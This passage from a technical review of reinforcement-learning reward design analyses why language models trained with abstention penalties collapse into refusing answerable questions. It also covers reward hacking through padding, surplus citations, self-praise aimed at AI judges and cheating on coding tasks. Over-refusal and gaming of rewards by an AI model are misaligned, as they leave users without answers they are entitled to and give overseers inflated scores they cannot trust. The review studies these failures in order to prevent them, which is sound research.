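The best-known success is TruthRL, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025. It uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) credit such rewards with reducing hallucination rates by 19.1%.

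Pan and colleagues object that a fixed reward for abstaining treats all questions as equally difficult. Their method estimates each question's difficulty from p̂, the share of correct attempts in the group, and sets the reward for abstaining to 1 − 2p̂. The reward is therefore 1 if every attempt fails and −1 if every attempt succeeds.

This does not move the threshold. An attempt has an expected reward of 2p̂ − 1, so abstaining is better when 1 − 2p̂ is greater than 2p̂ − 1, which is again when p̂ is below 50%. The new reward only doubles the margin on either side:

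| Success rate of attempts | Expected reward for an attempt | Gain from abstaining, TruthRL | Gain from abstaining, variable reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.8 | −0.8 | −1.6 |

When Pan and colleagues used the variable reward directly in GRPO, it raised the group's mean reward on hard questions and weakened the signal from rare correct answers. TIAR therefore computes the usual advantages first, then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantages of abstentions. This adjustment is also zero when p̂ is 50%, so the threshold doesn't change. If every reply in a group abstains, TIAR has no attempts from which to estimate p̂ and makes no adjustment.

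Training with TIAR led to better abstention decisions than training with the fixed reward on 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, with almost the same average accuracy (72.6% against 72.7%). Neither reward led to runaway refusal. Each result comes from a single training run, so the comparison is weak evidence that a wider margin helps.

### A search agent that refused everything

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *To Answer or to Abstain*, where they trained an agent that searches Wikipedia to answer questions. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal a fixed amount, so answering had a higher expected reward than refusing only when the agent's chance of being right exceeded that amount. Some runs started from an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, and others from the same model after it had learned from 5,000 examples how to search.

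| Starting model | Reward for refusing | Correct | Refused | Accuracy on attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0% | 92.1% | 0% |
| Taught to search | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Taught to search | 0.20 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Taught to search | 0.80 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% |

With a reward of 0.05 for refusing, a rational agent would attempt every question it had more than a 5% chance of answering correctly. The ordinary model instead learned to refuse 99.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues call this reward hacking, but the policy scored badly even on the reward it was trained to maximize. It earned about 0.05 per question, a tenth of what the agent trained without a refusal reward earned by answering.

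Zhang and colleagues point out that refusing is much easier than completing a multi-step search. Group normalisation probably made this worse. If a group contains seven wrong answers and one refusal, the refusal gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.5. A model that often fails early in training would produce many such groups. The examples may have protected the other runs by making correct answers common from the start.

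As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues set a separate refusal reward for each question. They measure an earlier model's success rate p on the question and give a reward of 1 − p^γ for refusing, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A further correction lowers the reward when the agent refuses more often than expected and raises it when the agent refuses less often. Without that correction, the agent should answer when p is greater than 1 − p^γ. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 therefore lowers the threshold for answering from 50% to about 25%. At γ = 0.2, the ordinary model learned to refuse 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% correctly. The model that could already search refused 19.2% and answered 52.9% correctly.

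### Penalties below and above the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, varied the error penalty itself. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics problems, of which it got 70.1% right when it answered. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining earn the same on average when λ is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties below and above this value, without dividing by the group's standard deviation:

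| Error penalty λ | Answering threshold | Runs | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | 2 | at least 99% |

At the highest penalty, the model declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, which a rational agent would have answered. At penalties below 2.34, it attempted most problems where its success rate was below the threshold. Whether it answered therefore depended more on its average accuracy than on its chance of solving each problem.

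The run with a penalty of 2.93 started below its threshold but kept answering, because its accuracy on the training problems passed 75% within 40 steps. In the two runs with a penalty of 9.38, accuracy reached 77% and 80%, well short of the required 90%, before the model stopped answering.

Bottman and Oblomkov's main subject is bluffing, which follows the same arithmetic. Suppose a model has to judge whether a computer program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it earns r if a checker confirms the failure. If it answers "correct", it earns b without any check. On a buggy program, "correct" is then a bluff that always pays. If the model finds a valid failing input with probability p, honesty pays better when

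p × r / b > 1

The abstention reward has the same form. Adding λ to all its payoffs gives a guaranteed λ for "I don't know", 1 + λ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The researchers tested this rule in seven conditions covering logic puzzles, code and abstention. No run that started with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Some runs that started just below 1 also avoided collapse, because the model learned to justify its honest answers faster than training removed them. At a ratio of 0.95 on one logic task, the share of honest answers fell in all four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In four control runs, a lottery decided whether honest answers were rewarded, with the same initial odds but no benefit from improving, and the share of honest answers ended at 1% or less in all four.

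Increasing the reward for honesty has a limit, because the models also have to recognise correct programs. At a reward ratio of 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Starting with a high reward for honesty and then lowering it worked better. On a harder logic task, three runs that first trained with rewards only for valid justifications stayed at least 67% honest after the reduction. Three runs that had the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%, and none recovered past 47%.

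The collapsed models retained the relevant knowledge. On one logic task, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before training still separated the two kinds of puzzle when applied to the collapsed models, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

### How the push and the pull vanish together

The KL penalty should help preserve a model's initial tendency to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains why the penalty fails to do this as a model stops answering. The gradient in the title is the direction and strength of the change that raises the reward fastest.

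Let a be the probability that the agent attempts a question, and m = p − λ(1 − p) the expected reward for an attempt. The average reward is then a × m. Training adjusts a through its log-odds, v = ln(a/(1 − a)), and a small increase in v raises a by a(1 − a) times as much. Training therefore changes v in proportion to a(1 − a) × m, the gradient of the average reward with respect to v.

If a₀ and v₀ are the starting values, the KL penalty on the choice between answering and abstaining is β times

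a × ln(a/a₀) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − a₀))

The slope of this expression with respect to a is v − v₀. Converting it to a slope with respect to v brings in the same factor, a(1 − a), so the total push is

a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

As *a* approaches zero, so does the shared factor, which shrinks both the reward's push and the KL penalty's pull toward zero. The reward's push shrinks because an agent that hardly ever answers produces almost no graded answers to learn from. The KL penalty's pull shrinks because the penalty averages over the policy's own outputs, so answers the policy has stopped giving barely count.

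The table shows this for a question with a 30% chance of success, an error penalty of 4.5, β = 0.01 and a policy that starts by answering 88% of the time:

| Chance of an attempt | Average reward | Push from the reward | Pull back from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | −2.51 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 50% | −1.43 | −0.71 | 0.0050 |
| 1% | −0.029 | −0.028 | 0.00065 |
| 0.01% | −0.00029 | −0.00029 | 0.000011 |

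The average reward rises towards zero throughout, so a developer who watches only that curve sees steady improvement. The KL penalty would stop the probability of answering from falling further only when it reached about 10⁻¹²³.

### Three conditions for collapse

A penalty of 4.5 sets the threshold at 82%, so the agent is right to decline a question with a 30% chance of success. The damage comes when it also stops answering questions that it would usually get right. In Che and colleagues' model, this requires three conditions:

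1. Answering everything loses points on average, because the average chance of success is below the threshold.
2. The decisions on different questions depend on a shared internal signal of limited range, so a push on one question affects the others.
3. Abstention is an action that the agent chooses during training.

Suppose an agent has a 25% chance of answering correctly on 80% of the training questions and a 95% chance on the rest. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 4.5, the expected reward for an attempt is −3.125 on the hard questions and +0.725 on the easy ones. Answering everything scores −2.355 on average, answering nothing scores 0, and answering only the easy questions scores 0.145. If a shared tendency to answer governs both kinds of question, the losses on hard questions outweigh the gains on easy ones, so training reduces that tendency. The agent then makes too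 few attempts to learn quickly which questions are worth answering.

In the model, removing any one condition prevents the collapse. For example, if every question had its own log-odds and the KL penalty were weak, each decision would settle on the correct side of the threshold.

Under further assumptions that can be checked against a run's training records, Che and colleagues prove that the average loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time, so cutting the loss to a tenth takes about ten times as long. The agent can still escape by learning to favour the easy questions, but this may take far longer than any realistic training run. In some simulations, abstaining was still the agent's most likely choice on every question after 10 million units of training time.

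A bonus for varied outputs, another common restraint, does not help because it has the same vanishing factor. Reversing the KL penalty to KL(reference ‖ policy) does help. This version averages over the reference model's outputs, so it still penalizes the policy when it stops giving answers that the reference model gives. In the model, this keeps the answering rate above a minimum roughly proportional to β.

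### How normalisation erases the penalty

Group normalisation adds a separate problem once answers become rare. Suppose a group of G replies contains one answer with reward r and G − 1 abstentions with reward 0. The group's mean is r/G and its standard deviation is |r| × √(G − 1)/G, so the answer's advantage is

(r − r/G) / (|r| × √(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1)

The advantage is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one, but its size doesn't depend on the penalty λ. With eight replies, it is +2.65 for a correct answer and −2.65 for a wrong one, whether λ is 1 or 9. The expected push is proportional to p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 50%, so training behaves as if the penalty were 1.

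This happens when the probability of answering is well below 1/G, so that most groups contain at most one answer. With a designed penalty of 4.5, training then encourages answers to questions with a 50% to 82% chance of success, which the penalty was meant to discourage. When answers are more common, normalisation changes the speed of training, but training still discourages these answers as intended. The two effects balance at an answering rate of around 1/G, so the group size determines how often the agent abstains on these questions.

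Some training methods discard groups in which all rewards are equal and sample new ones. Che and colleagues show that this does not prevent the collapse. Each training step becomes more effective but needs more samples, and the expected push from the reward is unchanged for the same number of samples.

### The collapse in language models

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, with three training runs, on short factual questions. The penalty was 4.5. In the training set, 80% of the questions were ones the model usually got wrong, and 20% were ones it got right at least 90% of the time. The model had to start with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, each a single token, so the researchers could read the exact probability that it would attempt an answer. They did not use group normalisation, so it couldn't have caused the collapse.

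The researchers tracked 500 other questions that the model could answer reliably. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time on average, so it had not lost the knowledge.

Each run had a control in which the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty and random sampling the same. The median stayed at 1.000 in the control, which is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse. At the end of training, the reward gradient was zero in the collapsed models and 108 in the control. The KL penalty's gradient had also nearly vanished, as the theory predicts.

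A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version, which initially answered only about half of the questions it could answer, also collapsed by step 10. Its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered to 1.0 by step 7,943. The recovery was uneven, since the average probability was only 0.65 at the end. The run confirms that a model can escape the collapse, but a developer who stopped after 5,000 steps would have had a model that refused almost everything.

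These experiments show that the failure can happen in a real language model, but Che and colleagues built the training set to meet their first condition, and all the models came from one family. The experiments did not test refusals in the model's own words, without a forced choice at the first token.

### Applying the threshold only in use

Che and colleagues' repair removes the choice to abstain from training. The agent must answer every question and also report a confidence c. Its reward is

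α × correctness + 1 − (outcome − c)²

where correctness and outcome are both 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the correctness reward combined with the Brier score, as in Damani and colleagues' method. Che and colleagues require α to be greater than 1, so that improving always pays, even on a question the agent has almost no chance of getting right. Their experiments used α = 2.

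The agent answers every question during training, so every answer provides feedback on its reported confidence. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the reported confidence c is 2(p − c), where p is the probability that the answer is correct, so it is zero only when the report is accurate. After deployment, the system withholds any answer whose reported confidence is below a threshold. Developers can set different thresholds for different users without retraining the model.

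In simulations where the agent had a good internal signal of its chances, the best possible policy answered 46.9% of questions. An agent trained with the repair answered 44.2% and scored 97% of the best possible score, while one trained to abstain answered none. In the 1.5-billion-parameter language model, the repair raised coverage from 47% to 78–81% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. In the single 7-billion-parameter run, coverage reached 98% and accuracy reached 94%.

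The evidence for better confidence reports is weaker. Their average squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.22 in the smaller model and ended at 0.05 in the larger one. If the accuracy figures cover the same questions, the smaller model would have had an error of 0.21 by always reporting 69% confidence, and the larger one about 0.06 by always reporting 94%. Much of the apparent improvement could therefore come from better answers.

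A small added component calculated the language model's confidence from its internal activity after the model read the question, so the model did not state its confidence in words or numbers. It is unclear whether the repair would work as well with written reports, since Kumaran found that stated confidence partly tracks commitment. The proofs also assume an automatic grader, and a judge that gives credit for hedged answers would weaken them.

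### Stating a target in the prompt

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) keeps abstention as an action but lets the user set the threshold. The prompt includes a target t, such as 80%, and the model should answer only if its chance of being correct is above t. In training, the error penalty is t/(1 − t), which puts the answering threshold at t.

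An earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues failed because the model abstained equally often whatever the target. A paper by He and colleagues traces this largely to group normalisation. Che and colleagues' calculation covers a single answer among abstentions, but the size of the penalty cancels out in any group with only two different rewards. If six of eight replies abstain and two are wrong, each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.73 at every target. Most groups in training had only one or two different rewards.

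He and colleagues therefore stopped dividing by the standard deviation. This exposed the model to very large penalties, since a 90% target sets λ to 9, so they multiplied all rewards by (1 − t)^b. At b = 1 and a 90% target, a correct answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.9. Scaling every reward by the same amount leaves the threshold unchanged. Training was unstable at b = 0, and the model failed to distinguish the targets when b was 1 throughout, so they raised b gradually from 0 to 1.

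Raising the target from 10% to 90% made a 4-billion-parameter model abstain on about 49% of questions, up from 19%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. With the division by the standard deviation restored, the model again behaved almost the same at every target.

The model responds to the target but doesn't always meet it. With a target of 90%, its accuracy was 81%. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, even a 30-billion-parameter model fell short of its targets by an average of 37 percentage points.

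He and colleagues also compared their method with Damani and colleagues' confidence reports, using an outside rule to withhold answers whose reported confidence was below the target, t. They scored a correct answer at 1 − t and a wrong one at −t. Neither approach was clearly better in this comparison. Averaged over the benchmarks, the confidence reports scored higher with the smaller model (0.173 against 0.153), while the stated targets scored higher with the larger one (0.188 against 0.146).

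These results show that training a model to abstain doesn't always lead to collapse, even at high targets. Che and colleagues' first condition may not have held for much of this training. For the training targets, He and colleagues set one in ten to zero and spread the rest evenly between 0 and 90%. With this mix, a model that answers everything loses points at the start only if its accuracy is below about 58%, and at the end only if it is below about 40%. The target in the prompt also gives the model an easy way to tell when to be cautious.

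### Whether the successes contradict the theory

Che and colleagues argue that TruthRL and TIAR are consistent with their result. Both use a penalty of 1, so normalisation to an effective penalty of 1 did not distort the threshold. This doesn't explain why the models kept answering, but Che and colleagues suggest that the training questions, which may come with retrieved documents, were easy enough that models could gain points by answering all of them.

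That is plausible, but Che and colleagues did not measure it. Pan and colleagues write that the model didn't know enough to answer many of their training questions, so its average chance of success may have been below 50%. If so, something else must have prevented the collapse, perhaps the freedom to refuse in ordinary words. Che and colleagues also warn that reward would rise during a collapse, but Pan and colleagues' models were still answering correctly on the benchmark.

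Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment suggests that rising accuracy can also solve the problem. At a penalty of 2.93, answering every question lost points at first, but the model's accuracy rose quickly enough that answering everything stopped losing points. Che and colleagues' theory also allows for this.

The first condition could easily arise on hard factual questions. Che and colleagues note that only three of the models first tested on AA-Omniscience scored above zero. They infer that training the others on such questions with a penalty of 1 would initially push them towards collapse. This assumes that each model abstains below a sharp confidence threshold, which may not be true.

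### Whether the collapse is gaming

In Che and colleagues' analysis, the score measures exactly what the designers want, so an agent has no gap between proxy and quality to exploit. In the example with 80% hard questions, collapse raises the score from −2.355 to 0, so by the designers' standard an agent that never answers is better than one that answers everything. It also does better than the starting model, so it does not meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. The problem is that training misses the better policy, which scores 0.145.

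Group normalisation cancels the size of the penalty for wrong answers, which can make an agent answer questions that it should decline. This does not count as gaming either, because the behaviour comes from the training algorithm, and changing the designed penalty would not remove it. The extra length that comes from GRPO's loss is a similar effect.

If the penalty of 4.5 overstated the harm of errors, the same collapse would be gaming through strategic abstention, and the rise from −2.355 to 0 would hide a loss of useful answers.

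## How several forms of gaming combine or replace one another

A single reward can produce verbosity, displayed confidence and abstention together. For example, rewarding long, technical text may leave an agent no room to answer. A reward designed to prevent one kind of gaming can also reward another.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on yes-or-no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning. The prompt told the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The reward ignored the answer and scored three surface features:

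reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × words

Each feature is measured in standard deviations from its average in 24 outputs from the starting model, capped at 3 in either direction. The average length was 108 words, and the reward for length stopped rising at about 308 words. One standard deviation was therefore about 67 words, and each extra word up to the cap added about 0.0045 points.

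The researchers then tested the model on 320 new questions:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per output | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per output | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per output | 107 | 193 |
| Outputs with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |

Missing answers account for the whole fall in overall accuracy, from 0.500 to 0.072. The share of questions the model answered fell from 0.900 to 0.109, while its accuracy on those questions rose from 0.556 to 0.657. The model wrote more, sounded more like a lawyer and, in effect, abstained on nine questions out of ten.

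The fall looks large partly because a missing answer counts as an error. The model got about 160 questions right and 128 wrong before training, and 23 right and 12 wrong afterwards. If each error loses one point and abstaining loses none, its score per 100 questions fell only from 10 to 3.4, because its right answers had only modestly outnumbered its wrong ones to begin with. If each error loses more than about 1.2 points, the model scores higher after training than before, although users would have to read 193 words without getting an answer.

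The KL penalty hardly restrained any of this. On a separate set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476. By then the KL divergence was only 0.007, so at β = 0.02 the penalty reduced the policy's reward by about 0.00015 points.

### Whether the model declined or ran out of room

Sahoo and Shenk explain the missing answers with a proposition about the "Saul Goodman equilibrium", named after the lawyer in the television series *Better Call Saul*. They assume that citations, legal terms and length do not depend on whether an output contains an answer. Under this assumption, an agent that never answers receives at least as much reward as any agent with the same averages for those three features. It receives more reward than an agent that sometimes gives a terse answer, such as "Answer: Yes".

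An essay that ends with an answer earns the same reward as one without an answer if their length and other features are equal. Adding an answer to a finished essay raises the reward by about 0.009 points because it adds two words. The comparison with terse answers depends on length, so the assumption of equal features fails if answers tend to be shorter. Sahoo and Shenk's argument shows only that such a reward gives no reason to answer, although they call abstention the optimal response.

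The token limit offers a simpler explanation. Outputs could not exceed 256 tokens in training or testing, and the answer had to come last. Average length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to 250 over the second half of training, and ended at exactly 256. The reward for length kept rising up to 308 words, but only about 200 words fit within the limit, at roughly 1.3 tokens per word. If a model writes until it hits the limit, its output is cut off before the last line, so the answer is missing even if the model would have given one.

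Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether the model learned not to answer or its answers were cut off by the 256-token limit. The limit explains the evidence with fewer assumptions, because the training rewarded length directly and gave the model almost no incentive to omit two words. They suggest testing the trained model again with a higher limit. If the answers return, the limit was responsible. Developers could also count the outputs that ended before 256 tokens without an answer, since the limit cannot explain those.

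The result also affects whether the missing answers count as gaming. The padding counts as gaming because the reward selected for it. If raising the limit is enough to restore the answers, their loss was a side effect of the padding.

Remedies depend on the cause too. If the output limit cuts off answers, asking for the answer first and capping the reward for length at a point below that limit would help. If the model has learned to leave answers out, Sahoo and Shenk suggest penalising missing answers or adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A bare answer scores about −1.1 on surface features, while outputs late in training averaged about 1.0, so they calculate that the correctness reward needs a weight above roughly 2 before a short, correct answer can match them.

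That calculation assumes the answer is correct. At the starting model's accuracy of 55.6%, an answer earns an average of 0.556 − 0.444, or about 0.11. A short answer would need a weight of about 19 to catch up. A smaller weight would encourage the model to add an answer to its long text but leave the padding in place.

The experiment used one model, one random seed and one set of reward weights. The 65.7% accuracy after training is based on about 35 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 79%. On the set of 84 questions, the trained model answered only five and got one right. These results cannot show whether it kept its ability to answer legal questions.

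### Why the warning score failed

To detect this kind of failure, Sahoo and Shenk devised a "Confidence Theater Score", which rates how lawyerly an output looks from 0 to 1. It combines the same three features as the reward, with weights of 0.40 for citations, 0.35 for legal terms and 0.25 for word count. One extra citation raises the score as much as 1.6 extra words, and outputs contain far more words than citations, so the score mostly measures length. In one example, a correct two-word answer scored 0.445, while a 203-word non-answer with no citations or legal terms scored 0.988.

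The average score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 during training. A developer could not have told from this rise that the model was gaming the score, because the score would have risen just as much if the longer outputs had been better. By the end, nearly every output scored close to 0.99, so the developer could not have used the score to tell good outputs from bad ones either.

A check on quality must therefore measure something the reward does not. Successful training increases the rewarded features by design, so an increase in them doesn't show whether quality improved. Correctness was a useful check in this experiment because it was not part of the reward, and training could have raised or lowered it.

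Sahoo and Shenk's citation check accepts any case name if each party's name has at least three letters. All 12 case names it found in the trained model's outputs passed, including "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times. Only a search of a legal database could show whether such cases exist.

Their "regret gap" does use correctness. It is the rise in the proxy reward minus the part that a rise in correctness can explain, which comes to 1.10 points at the end of training. The conversion between the two scales comes from the first tenth of training, which assumes that the proxy and true quality moved together during that period. But accuracy was already falling by then, so the size of the gap means little.

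A separate test can also have the same bias as the reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus for self-praise to an AI judge's scores. The model trained with the bonus scored lower on an instruction-following test than one trained without it (23.7 versus 33.3), but higher on Arena-Hard, a general test scored by another AI judge (10.5 versus 8.5). They suspect that this second judge favored the same style. This explanation is uncertain, because a model trained with the same bonus on health questions did worse on Arena-Hard.

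A robot's success rate can rise while one type of failure also becomes more common. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots trained with a reward model that judges images of their work. Some robots succeeded more often and also handled the wrong object more often, because both outcomes replaced low-scoring attempts that had made little progress. Scoring the untrained robot's failures predicted where this would happen, because wrong-object attempts already scored higher than the attempts they would replace.

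### Padding that a word count misses

A text can be padded without getting longer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and login method. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so another program can calculate exactly which features determine each decision.

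The true reward combines precision, the share of cited features that matter, with recall, the share of the necessary features that the explanation cites:

true reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The true reward also includes small penalties for overlong explanations and for stating the wrong decision. The researchers compared it with two flawed rewards, one that checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision and one that measured only recall. Neither penalizes surplus features. An explanation that cites eight features when only three matter can score a perfect 1.00 for sufficiency, but its precision of 3/8 gives it a true reward of 0.55.

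The starting model had an average true reward of 0.731. Training changed it as follows, with two runs for each of the first two rewards:

| Reward used in training | Features cited | Words | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 5.3 to 3.9; 4.0 to 3.8 | 65 to 54; 67 to 50 | 0.838; 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 6.0 to 7.5; 5.1 to 8.6 | 65 to 57; 68 to 58 | 0.667; 0.639 |
| Recall only | 6.1 to 7.4 | 70 to 60 | 0.692 |

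Under both flawed rewards, the model cited more features in fewer words. A developer who monitored length would have seen an apparent improvement. But the experiment doesn't show that pressure to be brief caused the extra citations, because explanations also became shorter under the true reward, and there was no comparison run without the length penalty.

Ten further runs of the sufficiency reward, on different software and with two small models, ended between 0.017 and 0.096 below training on the true reward, compared with an average loss of 0.218 originally. The loss was more than twice its standard error in seven of the ten runs.

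The true reward can also hide this padding. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested the models on five real access policies, the one trained for sufficiency had the highest combined score, 0.779, compared with 0.728 for the model before any training, though the difference was within the margin of error. The padding had raised recall to 0.965 while lowering precision only slightly, so recall and precision need separate monitoring.

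### Abstention or errors in counterexample search

A change in reward can also shift failures from one kind to another without changing the success rate. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that looks for counterexamples to false mathematical claims, each made by removing one assumption from a true theorem. The model either proposes a mathematical object, written as a line of code, or writes NONE to indicate that no counterexample exists. A program checks whether the object meets the remaining assumptions and makes the conclusion fail.

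Their "sparse" reward looks only at the conclusion and at whether the code is readable. Their "dense" reward also gives credit for each assumption met and for correct formatting, and penalises NONE:

| Output | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexample | 1 | 1 |
| Conclusion fails, but an assumption does too | 1 | 0.75 or more, but below 1 |
| All assumptions hold, but so does the conclusion | 0 | 0.35 |
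| NONE | 0 | −0.20 |
| Unreadable code | −1 | about −1 |

On 201 test claims, the success rates were almost identical, at 49.7% with the sparse reward and 50.2% with the dense one. But the model wrote NONE on 10% of the claims after sparse training and only 2% after dense training. After dense training, it instead produced more objects that met every assumption without disproving the claim.

Zouak and colleagues attribute the extra abstention to the tie between NONE and a wrong counterexample. A tie alone doesn't favour abstaining, since any chance of success makes an attempt worth more than 0. The penalty for unreadable code can make abstaining the better choice, because NONE earns more on average whenever unreadable code is more likely than success. Before this training, 18% of the model's test outputs were unreadable. Under the dense reward, a model that expects at best a near miss worth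 0.35 still gains by trying, unless its risk of unreadable code is above about 40%.

Every claim in training was false, so NONE was always a mistake there, though it is the correct answer for a true theorem. With the same style of prompt as in training, the model recognised 66% of 347 true theorems after sparse training and 33% after dense training, averaged over four runs. With a direct question about whether a theorem was true, the gap shrank to 75% after sparse training and 71% after dense training, and it reversed in one run.

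The caution also kept the model with sparse training from disproving a false claim. The claim gave x⁴ − 2(a + b)x² + (a − b)² as the simplest polynomial for √a + √b, even when a is a perfect square. The model with sparse training wrote NONE, while the model with dense training disproved the claim with a = 1 and b = 2, for which x² − 2x − 1 is simpler.

### What a changed reward may invite

Wang and Huang compare repeated fixes for reward hacking to whack-a-mole, and their model of limited effort shows why gaming can shift from one feature to another. Suppose that accuracy has an effective weight of 1, and that length and citations each have a weight of 2. If the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it, the split of effort that maximizes reward is proportional to the squares of the weights, or 1 to 4 to 4. Accuracy gets 11% of the effort, and length and citations get 44%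 each. If the developer stops rewarding length, accuracy's share improves to 20%, but the share spent on citations also grows, to 80%.

Something similar happened when Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, added penalties during training. Every five steps, a language model checked for undesirable patterns that the reward model seemed to favour and could add a penalty for one. In a counselling task, it found 20 such patterns over 200 steps. The most common patterns became rarer under a penalty but did not disappear, and new ones kept appearing. The final score on an outside counselling test was still higher with the penalties, at 3.80 compared with 3.37 without them. Retraining the reward model on the patterns already found did not prevent further gaming.

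Penalising one form of gaming does not always shift it to another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) studied models that cheat on programming tasks. Raising a flat penalty for detected cheating cut the total rate of cheating from 38% to 15% on one set of new problems and from 14% to 3% on another. The penalty requires a way to recognise cheating during training.

Three other studies show what can happen when a score measures only part of the desired behaviour. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a study of emotion recognition, synonyms did not affect the score, so the model listed many emotions to improve its chance of a match, which made its answers both verbose and noncommittal. *AdaptEvo* (2026) trained moderation models with separate scores for reasoning and decisions. In two of three runs, the reasoning score rose while agreement with the reference decisions fell, in one case from 0.569 to 0.455. *Multimodal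 Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that refuse harmless or ambiguous requests when the reward is lopsided.

In the table below, "observed" means that an experiment or a deployed system showed the invited behaviour. "Arithmetic" means only that the behaviour would raise the reward.

| Reward change | Gaming it discourages | Gaming it may invite | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
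| Charge for each word | Padding | Omitting useful warnings, or packing surplus citations into fewer words | Arithmetic |
| Pay for citations | Unsupported claims | Surplus citations | Observed by Sahoo and Shenk |
| Pay for sufficient reasons | Omitting reasons | Surplus reasons | Observed by Arunkumar and colleagues |
| Pay only for the precision of reasons | Surplus reasons | Citing one safe reason and omitting the rest | Arithmetic |
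| Penalise missing answers | Non-answers | Guesses in the right format | Arithmetic |
| Raise the penalty for wrong answers | Guessing | Refusing questions the agent could answer | Observed by Che and colleagues |
| Give the Brier term a weight above 1 | Exaggerated confidence | Giving up with a reported confidence of 0 | Observed by Tan and colleagues |
| Give partial credit | Giving up | Near misses offered as solutions | Observed by Zouak and colleagues |
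| Remove partial credit and the penalty for giving up | Near misses offered as solutions | Abstention | Observed by Zouak and colleagues |
| Penalise bad edits but not questions | Risky edits | Needless clarifying questions | Observed at Cursor by Jackson and colleagues |
| Pay for any matching label | Missing a correct label | Long lists of guesses | Observed in *AffectGPT-RL* |
| Score the reasoning as well as the decision | Lucky guesses | Reasoning that scores well while decisions get worse | Observed in *AdaptEvo* |
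| Penalise harmful answers more than needless refusals | Harmful answers | Refusing harmless requests | Observed in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* |

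## General safeguards against proxy failure

Length and error penalties target faults that developers already anticipate, but general safeguards also have to work against faults nobody has found yet. Developers can limit how far training moves the policy, use a score that is harder to exploit, or watch for signs that the score is diverging from true quality.

### Limiting optimisation

The KL penalty, the charge for moving away from the starting model, is only as useful as its strength, β. For a fixed proxy reward, the policy that does best under the penalty has a simple form:

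share of a reply ∝ its share in the reference model × e^(proxy reward / β)

For the assistant with brief, full and padded replies, in the version where a padded reply has a quality of 5, this gives:

| β | Brief | Full | Padded | Proxy reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25% | 70% | 5% | 5.85 | 6.60 |
| 4 | 8% | 82% | 10% | 6.77 | 7.29 |
| 2 | 2% | 82% | 16% | 7.20 | 7.40 |
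| 1 | 0% | 65% | 34% | 7.68 | 6.96 |
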